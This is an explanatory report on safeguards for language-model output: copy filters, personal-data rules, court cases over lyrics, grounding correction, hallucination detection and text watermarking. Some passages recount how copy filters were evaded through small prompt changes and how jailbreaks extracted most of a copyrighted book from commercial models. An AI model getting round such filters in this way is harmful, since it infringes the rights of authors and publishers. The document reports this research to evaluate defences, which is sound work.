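Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used a Bloom filter to index an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. Storing every run of ten tokens took 40.5 gigabytes, and storing only runs that occurred repeatedly took 1.6. This saves space, but a Bloom filter doesn't record where a run came from. Copilot can list files and licences, so GitHub's index must hold more information than a Bloom filter does.

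### Copies that are not exact

Ippolito and colleagues used their index to build a filter that allows no exact copying. Whenever the model's next token would complete a ten-token run in the index, the filter removes that token from the distribution and the model picks another. But this may change only about one token in ten. The model can continue with a misspelling, a synonym or different punctuation and then return to the memorised text, so a human reader would still recognise the output as a copy.

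Copilot's filter had the same weakness in 2022. With blocking on, Copilot still produced recognisable copies of public code after small stylistic changes to the prompt, and sometimes after no changes. The researchers reported this to GitHub and OpenAI, whose model Copilot used, before submitting the paper. GitHub now states on its settings page that Block mode also withholds a "near match", but doesn't define the term. The 2022 result may therefore not apply to the current filter, but GitHub gives no figures showing how much has changed.

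Near-copies are hard to block because there are so many of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that a passage of 50 tokens has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens, if the model has a vocabulary of 32,000. No provider could put them all in an index. Most are nonsense that a model would almost never write, so the researchers search for the likely ones and add up their probabilities:

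near-copy risk = Σ p(v | opening), over every version v within a set number of edits of the original

In one test, an early Llama model given an opening from *The Great Gatsby* had a 14.3% chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, for a total of at least 35.8%. A filter that blocked only the exact continuation would therefore stop at most 40% of the copying in this example. A filter that looks for shorter runs of matching text would catch more, depending on where the changes fall. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the open model OLMo 2 could reproduce 1.42% of passages exactly, or 2.57% if near-copies counted. A passage counted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it from its opening, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary answers contain copied text.

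A different remedy is to rewrite copied passages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, describe BloomScrub, which checks 25-character runs in a finished answer against a Bloom filter and joins consecutive matches into longer quotes. If a quote is too long, a language model rewrites the answer and the check runs again. If long quotes remain after a set number of attempts, the system can decline to answer. On one set of news articles, the longest match with an original was 542 characters without protection, 73 with Ippolito and colleagues' filter and 54 with BloomScrub. On another set, the figures were 314, 164 and 50. BloomScrub barely changed accuracy on factual questions, while the older filter lowered it by two to three points. Instructing the model not to copy did not reduce the longest match on either set.

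When BloomScrub can decline to answer, it guarantees that its output contains no exact quote longer than the chosen length from the texts in its index. It doesn't guarantee that the rewritten version is different enough to avoid infringement. It also wouldn't suit Copilot's editor suggestions, because a rewrite takes far longer than 20 milliseconds and the new code would still have to work.

### How much commercial models reproduce

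Commercial models can reproduce much more than a paragraph. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried in August and September 2025 to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the US, from four commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book without a jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% with a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak, and it refused to continue after the first chapter, or 4.0% of the book.

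These percentages include only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so chance resemblance can't explain them. They are also the researchers' best results, obtained with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the companies may have improved their filters.

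The effect of training a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text may not last. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training on harmless material can cause a model to reproduce long copyrighted passages again. A company that lets customers adapt its models therefore has reason to keep checking the adapted models' outputs.

### Rules for personal data

Models can also memorise personal details, but a phone number is too short for a filter with a 150-character minimum to catch. An index of everyone's private details would itself be a serious privacy risk, so providers instead use rules that recognise the format of such details. Copilot cuts off or discards responses that contain email addresses, IP addresses, GitHub web addresses or passwords written into code, according to Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data*.

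A filter can detect payment card numbers with a fairly precise rule, because they have a known length and end in a check digit. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. But this is a test number that belongs to nobody and that programmers use when they build payment pages, so a coding assistant with this rule would block a legitimate example. About one in ten random numbers of the right length also passes, so the filter can mistake an order number for a card number.

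Other formats are less distinctive. Four numbers separated by dots may be an IP address or a software version. A rule for postal addresses that looks for a number, a name and the word "Street" would flag "12 Wall Street banks" but miss an address with a house name and no number. Providers can use trained models to recognise addresses from context, though these also make mistakes.

Even a correctly recognised address may be harmless, such as a company's published address or the user's own address in a letter they asked the chatbot to write. Comparing the answer with the prompt would identify details the user supplied, but it wouldn't show whether a detail from the training data was private.

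### Output filters in court

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, listing 500 songs. They asked the court for an early order that would, among other things, make Anthropic keep its existing protections against copied lyrics. The two sides settled that part in a *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), filed in a California federal court on 2 January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep those protections and apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of future models. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and then explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or state that it won't.

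The agreement sets no maximum error rate, so a single leaked lyric doesn't automatically breach it. But the court can act if Anthropic weakens the filter, whereas GitHub can presumably change its 65-lexeme minimum whenever it likes. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement didn't settle whether the company may train on lyrics.

The rest of the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in March the judge dismissed claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users, but let the publishers amend them. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes a later ruling that accepted an amended version of one such claim, in which the publishers alleged that Anthropic earns money each time a user requests lyrics and again when Claude supplies them. The court let the claim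 proceed without finding that Anthropic had infringed.

A German court went further in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA sued over lyrics by nine German authors that ChatGPT had largely reproduced in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found two acts of copying, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when the chatbot delivered them. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the outputs because simple prompts had produced them and OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional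 Court of Munich I* (2025), the court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed the authors' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them.

If this reasoning is upheld, an output filter can solve only part of a provider's legal problem, because the model still contains the lyrics even when the filter stops the chatbot from delivering them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop both reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

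Filters may matter more in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American rulings that found training can be fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works. An effective filter makes such evidence harder to obtain, even if the model has memorised the text. But *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model may produce near-copies of a work that nobody can extract word for word, so a plaintiff could still find evidence if the filter catches only exact matches.

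## Microsoft's correction of unsupported claims

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety lets developers rewrite unsupported statements in a model's output instead of blocking or deleting them. If a chatbot summarises a contract and misstates one of ten clauses, blocking the summary discards the nine correct ones, and deleting the wrong sentence can leave text that no longer makes sense. Microsoft announced a detector for unsupported statements in March 2024 and a preview of automatic correction that September. According to *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), customers had asked what they could do with flagged content besides block it.

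The feature checks whether an answer is grounded, meaning supported by documents the developer supplies, such as a company's manuals or an article that a user wants summarised. Unsupported statements are one kind of hallucination, the usual term for fluent text that is false or has no basis.

### One answer with three claims

The check first splits the answer into claims. Microsoft's detector, a language model trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one text supports another), then compares each claim with the documents. As kenarcher (2024) explains on Microsoft's blog, it judges whether the documents entail the claim, refute it or are neutral.

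Suppose a museum's leaflet reads: "We open at 10 a.m. every day except Monday. Adult tickets cost £8." A visitor asks a chatbot about the museum, and the answer contains three claims.

| Claim in the answer | What the leaflet says | Verdict | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 a.m. | The same | Entailed | Unchanged |
| It is closed on Sundays. | Open every day except Monday | Refuted | It is closed on Mondays. |
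| The café serves vegetarian food. | Nothing about a café | Neutral | Deleted |

In Microsoft's feature, each unsupported sentence triggers a new request to the generative model. The model compares the sentence with the documents and rewrites it if they contain relevant content. If they don't, the system may delete the sentence. Users see only the corrected version, so the application must hold back the text until the correction is ready.

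In the steps that katelynrothney lists, the rewrite goes to the user without a second check. A second check would catch a rewrite that introduced a new error, such as "It is closed on Mondays and Tuesdays". A developer can add one by submitting the corrected text again, but this increases the delay.

Microsoft still offered detection and correction in November 2026, but its documentation page *Groundedness detection* labels correction a preview and lists English as the only supported language. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit per request of 55,000 characters of source text, or roughly 9,000 words, and 7,500 characters of answer. A developer with a longer manual has to choose which parts to supply, and the system may flag a correct claim if the supporting passage isn't among them. Neither the announcements nor the documentation gives an accuracy figure.

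### When the source is wrong

The museum may well have a café with vegetarian food, in which case the correction deleted a true and useful sentence. The opposite problem, in which an answer matches its source but is false, is more serious.

Correction could introduce an error when the source is out of date. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source gives the rate as 4.5% as of July 2024, so the system changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the rate has since risen to 5%, the system has replaced a true statement with a false one. The new answer also omits the date, which would have warned the customer that the figure might be old.

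In another example, a medical summary gives the patient's name as Kevin, but the name in the record is Jane, so the system changes it to Jane. This correction is right if the model got the name wrong. But if the software had retrieved the wrong patient's record, the automatic correction would hide a mismatch that could have revealed the error. A hospital might therefore prefer to have a person review mismatched names.

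Microsoft tells developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that, according to Microsoft, the tool improves reliability but does not guarantee accuracy.

### Errors in the check itself

A fact-checker can make mistakes when it extracts claims from a text, before it checks them. Microsoft Research's *Claimify* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If the extracted claim omits that condition, a fact-checker will probably judge it false. Claimify discards opinions, uses context to resolve ambiguous references, and then writes claims that make sense on their own. In 99% of cases, the source sentence fully supports the extracted claim. However, Claimify extracts nothing from sentences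 it can't disambiguate, so a fact-checker that relies on it would leave those sentences unchecked.

Comparing claims with a source produces more errors. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft team's method. GPT-4 checks each sentence against the source, then rechecks the individual names, dates and other details in sentences that passed, because a model can overlook one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence. On four human-labelled sets of machine-written summaries, the method's F1 for detecting unsupported text averaged 0.75.

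The choice of threshold also affects the results. Lei and colleagues also tested AlignScore, a much smaller model that gives each text a consistency score. On one dataset, its F1, averaged over supported and unsupported texts, was 0.55 at the standard threshold of 0.5 and 0.83 at a threshold chosen to work best across all the datasets. A developer without labelled examples can't know which threshold to use.

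*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft used in its products, but doesn't say whether it is the Azure feature. The researchers found that only 5% of the statements that contradicted a source did so by introducing a new name or other entity, so a check for new entities alone would miss most errors. The system combines that check with two small models, one that judges whole sentences and one that marks individual words.

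On a difficult internal test, the word-marking model caught 67% of the faulty summaries, and 61% of its flags were correct. GPT-4 scored almost the same but took 7.9 seconds per request, compared with 1.3 for the word-marking model. The researchers examined 20 summaries on which GPT-4 and the human labellers disagreed, and concluded that the humans were wrong about 11, mostly because they had missed an error.

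### How often rewriting helps

Wang and colleagues also checked the whole process on 630 points from bullet-point summaries. The system flagged 25 points. A human labeller confirmed that 15 of them were wrong, and the rewriter fixed 10 of those 15. The other 10 flagged points were accurate, so rewriting them could introduce errors but not fix any.

Whether correction reduces the number of errors depends on three quantities. Let π be the share of flags that are correct, r the share of real errors that the rewriter fixes, and d the share of accurate statements that it spoils after a false flag. Correction removes more errors than it adds when

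π × r > (1 − π) × d

Here π is 0.6 and r is 0.67, so both π × r and 1 − π are 0.4. Correction therefore reduced the number of errors unless the rewriter spoiled all 10 accurate points. With a worse detector, where only one flag in five was correct, correction would add errors if the rewriter spoiled more than about one accurate statement in six. The researchers didn't report d, but their preferred rewriter can leave the text unchanged if it finds nothing wrong, which should keep d low. The labeller checked only flagged points, so the test didn't measure how many errors the system missed.

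Better repairs required more tokens. One version of the rewriter reasoned at length and rewrote the whole text. It fixed 66% of errors, as judged by GPT-4, and wrote 587 tokens on average. The preferred version reasoned briefly and rewrote only the faulty sentences, which took 130 tokens but fixed just 45%.

In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 3.2% of outputs. Rewriting flagged outputs instead of blocking them all reduced the share of outputs blocked to 0.58%, so fewer users went without an answer. The check took 1.2 seconds for a typical request. Rewriting added no delay for most users because only flagged outputs went to the rewriter, but it raised the 98th-percentile delay from 2.4 seconds to 7.1.

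By these figures, about four-fifths of the flagged outputs passed the system's check after rewriting, whereas the human labeller considered two-thirds fixed. The samples were different, so the gap may mean little. But a rewrite can also pass a detector without being correct, for example by making a false sentence vaguer.

Lei and colleagues compared answers before and after correction on three datasets. The first measure in the table is the share of answers in which their own checker found no unsupported claims. The second is AlignScore's rating. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text that people consider good.

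| Dataset | No unsupported claim found | AlignScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with planted errors | 49.5% → 66.0% | 57.5 → 76.1 | 38.5 → 39.6 |
| Answers to questions, with planted errors | 24.1% → 80.2% | 28.4 → 76.2 | 9.3 → 25.5 |
| Summaries with models' own errors | 88.3% → 96.2% | 82.0 → 90.8 | 31.7 → 31.3 |

The first measure is biased in the method's favour, because the same checker wrote the instructions for the rewrite. Scores from AlignScore, a separate model, also improved by a large amount, which is better evidence. The first measure also shows that the checker missed about half of the planted errors, if every summary in the first set contained one before correction, as the set-up implies.

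On the summaries with models' own errors, the most realistic of the three sets, correction slightly lowered ROUGE-1 but improved two other measures of text quality. The researchers suggest that the rewriter mainly removed irrelevant words. All these results are averages, so some answers could have become considerably worse.

### Checking answers without supplied documents

Many questions come with no documents to check an answer against, so evidence-based methods search for some. RARR writes search queries about an answer, retrieves web pages and edits the parts of the answer that conflict with them. Verify-and-Edit similarly edits the steps of a model's reasoning, mainly for questions where the model's repeated answers disagree. CRITIC has the model test its draft with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, revise it and repeat the process. These methods can use information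 newer than the model's training data, but they inherit any mistakes in the pages they find.

They are also slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, note that such methods may extract tens of claims from a single sentence, and each claim needs several searches and model calls.

Consistency-based methods need no outside evidence. They sample several answers to the same question from the model and measure how much the answers disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to find confabulations. This is the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random sample could give a different answer. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes give the correct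 answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answer KRAS G12D.

Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. They then calculate the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to meaning group c, and the sum is over all groups. The full method estimates P(c) by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it also works when the provider doesn't reveal probabilities.

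Suppose ten sampled answers about sotorasib all have different wording. Six mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names another target. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

If all ten meant G12C, it would be 0. Entropy calculated over the exact wording would be the same in both cases, ln 10 (about 2.30), so it couldn't be used to distinguish them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording.

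The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated the answers as different and wrongly predicted a confabulation. More fundamentally, it can't detect an error the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception it learned in training. A detector that compares answers with a reliable document can catch such errors, so the two approaches are complementary.

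Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Besides the ten answers, the software needs at least 18 entailment judgements to confirm that all ten mean the same thing, because it compares each of the nine later answers with an earlier one in both directions. Asking the model once whether its answer is true would take much less computation but seems to work less well. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) compares several detectors on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's judgements of its own answers were right 64.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.3% for SelfCheckGPT, a consistency method, with 15 samples per question.

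### Flagging invented names during generation

Obeso and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a detector on the model's internal activations, which Anthropic's weapons probe also uses. The detector scores each token as the model writes it, so it can flag an invented name, date or citation before the sentence ends. The researchers chose these details because they have clear boundaries in the text, whereas software often has to wait for a complete sentence to check a claim.

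To get training data, they had models write long answers full of specific details, and had Claude search the web to label each detail as supported or not. A human agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

On long answers from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the simplest detector had an AUROC of 0.87. A version with small trained additions to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The second detector also did well on medical answers, which weren't in its training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real details, it caught 72% of the invented ones.

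That error rate is too high for automatic correction. Suppose an answer contains 50 names and dates, 5 of them invented. On average, the detector would flag 3.6 of the invented details and 4.5 of the real ones, so most flags would be wrong. The detector can also miss false claims that link real details, such as a claim that the wrong scientist won a real prize, because neither name is invented.

Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the answer and substituting "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. Without this rule, Llama 3.3 attempted about 80% of the questions in a difficult factual test and got fewer than 30% of those right. The rule made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider that impractical for ordinary use.

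Other researchers are trying to make detection earlier and intervention more selective. *DRIFT* (2026) tests a detector on partial answers to multi-step questions and finds that AUROC is only 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with its first 5%. A system could therefore stop or redirect many doubtful answers near the beginning. *HALMES* (2026), which studies image-description models, warns that adjusting word choice at every step can spoil correct descriptions. Its method intervenes only when the preceding tokens resemble those that lead up to a false noun.

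A fast detector could also select what a slower one checks, as in Anthropic's cascade. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes a similar design for finding hallucinations. In the example with 50 details, the system would then search the web for about eight of them instead of all 50. A false flag would cause one unnecessary search, but the correct sentence would stay intact if the search found the right evidence. The detector would still miss 1.4 invented details on average, and these would reach the user.

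## SynthID-Text: a watermark in Gemini's word choices

A watermark lets a provider check later whether its model wrote a passage, whatever the passage is about, while classifiers, copy filters and fact-checkers examine what an answer contains. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since May 2024 using SynthID-Text, a system from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text influences which token Gemini picks when several would fit.

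### Labels, metadata and databases

Users can easily delete a visible label, so a provider might instead record a file's origin in its hidden metadata. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips it during an upload. Text loses it even more easily, because copying a paragraph into an email copies only the words. Other methods edit the finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting special characters. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), who introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that such edits can leave noticeable traces.

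A provider could store every answer instead of watermarking it, then search the collection when someone asks about a passage. Aaronson, a computer scientist whose main project during a two-year leave at OpenAI starting in 2022 was watermarking, raises two objections in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. First, confirming a match could reveal how other people have been using the chatbot. Second, a match means little if the text is something anyone would write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

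### Red and green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that divides the model's vocabulary into a new "green" list and "red" list before every token. A hash function turns the preceding token and a secret key into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. That number determines which tokens go on each list.

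In the simplest version, the model may write only green tokens. This makes the watermark easy to detect but can ruin the text. After "Barack", a model will almost certainly write "Obama", yet half of all keys would put "Obama" on the red list.

The improved version favours green tokens without forbidding red ones. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token. If δ is 2, each green token's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 and is red, while every alternative is green. Its new probability is

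0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 7.4) ≈ 0.93

so the model will still usually write it. If two synonyms each have a probability of 0.5 and only one is green, the green one rises to 0.88. The bias is therefore strongest where the model had a real choice.

To test a passage, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A person writing without the key should land on green about as often as chance predicts. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds that expectation, in standard deviations:

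z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. For a passage of 200 tokens, 128 of them green, and an expected share of one half,

z = (128 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 28 / 7.07 ≈ 3.96

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unwatermarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000, so this passage would fall just short. Real watermarked passages usually score much higher. In 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, an average of 159.5 tokens were green, which gives a z-score of about 8.4. The test detected the watermark in 98.4% of the passages, including all of the three-quarters with the highest entropy. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, often because the model was reproducing memorised human text.

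The calculation treats every token as new evidence, so repetition can distort the result. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human journalist who uses the full name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from one coincidence. To avoid this, the researchers count each pair of tokens only the first time it occurs.

The scheme also changes how often the model uses each word. Suppose the only plausible next words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and δ is 2. The first word's probability becomes 0.92 if only it is green, 0.17 if only the other is green, and stays at 0.6 if both have the same colour. With a large vocabulary split in half, the four combinations of colours are about equally common, so the average is

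(0.92 + 0.17 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 ≈ 0.57

The watermark would therefore make the model use its preferred word slightly less often. The effect is small here, but it occurs throughout the text, and a larger δ makes it worse.

### Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme

Aaronson's scheme avoids this distortion. It keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the random draw that picks a token. For each possible next token v, the key and the last few tokens produce a number R between 0 and 1. The system then writes the token with the largest value of

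R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the probability that the model gave to v. If the two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 get the numbers 0.5 and 0.7, their values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the system writes the second word. With another key, the numbers would differ and the first word might win.

Over many random keys, the first word is chosen exactly 60% of the time. *TextSeal* (2026) gives the proof, which starts from the fact that the token with the largest R^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(R)/p. When R is uniformly random, −ln(R)/p has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event with rate p. If one event happens 0.6 times an hour on average and another 0.4 times, the first event occurs before the second with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. The same reasoning works for any number of tokens, so each is chosen with the probability the model assigned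 to it.

When a watermark is said to leave the average next-token distribution unchanged, the average is over keys. With one key and the same preceding tokens, the numbers used to choose the next token are fixed, so the system makes the same choice whenever the model's probabilities are the same. A user who asks for ten versions of a slogan may therefore get less variety, even though each slogan is as good as it would be without the watermark.

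The watermark test recalculates R for each token in the passage. It then adds up −ln(1 − R), as *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) explains. Unwatermarked text averages 1 per token. The scheme tends to pick tokens with a high R, which raises the average to 1.5 when the model chooses between two equally likely tokens and to about 2.9 when it chooses among ten. If only one token is possible, the average stays at 1 and that position provides no evidence. A watermarked passage of 200 two-way choices would score about 300. Unwatermarked text of the same length would score about 200, typically varying by about 14.

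Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI didn't deploy it. Aaronson explained in *Theory and AI Alignment* in late 2025 that the company had worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and move to a competitor. He considers Google's system "extremely similar" to his own.

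### How tournament sampling works

SynthID-Text also starts by hashing the key together with the last four tokens. Several scoring functions then use the hash, each giving every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The scores look like coin flips to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores.

The system then runs a knockout tournament. With three scoring functions, it draws eight candidates from the model's next-token distribution, and a likely token can appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one in each pair with the higher score from the first function wins. It breaks ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and uses the second function to score them, and uses the third function for the final. Gemini outputs the winning token, and the process repeats for the next one.

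An example with one layer and two words shows how this leaves a pattern. Suppose a model describing the weather gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "chilly" 0.4. The system draws two candidates. Both are "cold" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both are "chilly" with probability 0.16, and there is one of each with probability 0.48.

If only "cold" scores 1, it wins every mixed match, so its probability rises to 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84. If only "chilly" scores 1, "cold" wins only when both candidates are "cold", so its probability falls to 0.36. If the two words have the same score, "cold" wins half of the mixed matches, so its probability stays at 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6.

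| Words that score 1 | Probability of "cold" | Probability of "chilly" | Chance that the chosen word scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "cold" | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Only "chilly" | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over keys | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Each of the four cases is equally likely under a random key, so "cold" keeps its probability of 0.6 on average. But the chosen word scores 1 62% of the time, compared with 50% without the watermark. Over a long passage, this excess of ones makes the watermark detectable.

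The average stays the same only if each match has exactly two competitors. With three, the probability of "cold" would be 0.936 if only "cold" scored, 0.216 if only "chilly" scored and 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.588. Dathathri and colleagues call this kind of configuration distortionary. It gives a stronger watermark but somewhat worse text, and Google doesn't use it in Gemini.

### Layers and the final score

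Each extra layer adds evidence, but usually less than the layer before. If the first layer has raised the probability of "cold" to 0.84, the choice is less uncertain and the second layer has less room to shift it. Averaged over all four cases, the chosen word scores 1 in the second layer about 61% of the time.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and each involves this same choice between two words. The first layer alone would produce about 124 ones, compared with 100 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 3.4. Two layers together would produce about 245, compared with 200 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 4.5.

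The experiments in the study mostly used 30 layers. A literal tournament of that size would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. The software can avoid drawing them by calculating how each layer changes the probabilities:

new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − S)

Here g(x) is the token's score in that layer, and S is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. If "cold" is the only token that scores 1, its new probability is 0.6 × (1 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.84, the same as in the tournament. After the last layer, the system samples from the resulting distribution.

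The simplest watermark test averages all the scores in a passage:

Score = (1 / mT) × Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ)

where m is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and gₗ(xₜ) the score of token t in layer l. Unwatermarked text should average about 0.5. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 layers has 6,000 scores, so by chance the average typically varies by only about 0.0065. An average of 0.53 would be more than four standard deviations too high.

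The test needs the key and the passage, but not the prompt or the language model, so it takes little computation. It also works on an extract, because each token's scores depend only on the four tokens before it. Other versions of the test give more weight to the early layers, where the watermark is stronger. The version used in most of the experiments learns from examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text to estimate the probability that a passage is watermarked.

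Repeated phrases cause a problem during generation as well as testing. If the same four tokens come up again, the same words get the same advantage, and the model can get stuck in a loop. SynthID-Text therefore applies the watermark only the first time a sequence of four tokens occurs in an answer, and uses an ordinary random draw after that. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this rule, called repeated context masking, also leaves the average probability of every complete answer unchanged, which is a stronger guarantee than one about single tokens. Different answers can still become more alike, because the system clears its record of used sequences when an answer ends. Keeping the record for longer would preserve more variety but watermark fewer tokens.

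### The test on 20 million Gemini responses

Before adopting the system, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

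Random assignment makes this good evidence that users didn't notice a loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about errors that users can't easily spot, since somebody who believes a false answer may still give it a thumbs-up. Raters in a smaller study judged correctness directly, comparing watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B, an open Google model. The 3,000 questions came from ELI5, a collection in which people ask for simple explanations. Raters had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no significant difference either.

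The watermark also adds little delay. Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds to generate a token without it and 15.615 with it, an increase of 0.57%. The Gumbel-max and red-green schemes added about half as much.

Commercial services speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This complicates watermarking, and Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to handle it. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

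### How length and entropy affect the test

To measure how often the test detects the watermark, the researchers had three small open models answer ELI5 questions. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers, then counted how many watermarked answers scored above it. The detection rate varies too much with the text's length and the model's settings for a single figure to describe the system. Longer answers contain more scores, so the test finds the watermark in more of them.

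At any given text length, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel-max. The gap was largest at low temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens), where entropy is low, and the two were similar when entropy was high. On 200-token passages, the distortionary version of SynthID-Text had a substantially higher detection rate than the red-green scheme for the same loss of quality.

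A test can also return no verdict when the score is close to the threshold. The researchers used this option to reach a 95% detection rate with 1% false positives on the passages that did get a verdict. Shorter passages generally go without a verdict more often, so the test doesn't necessarily identify 95% of everything a model writes.

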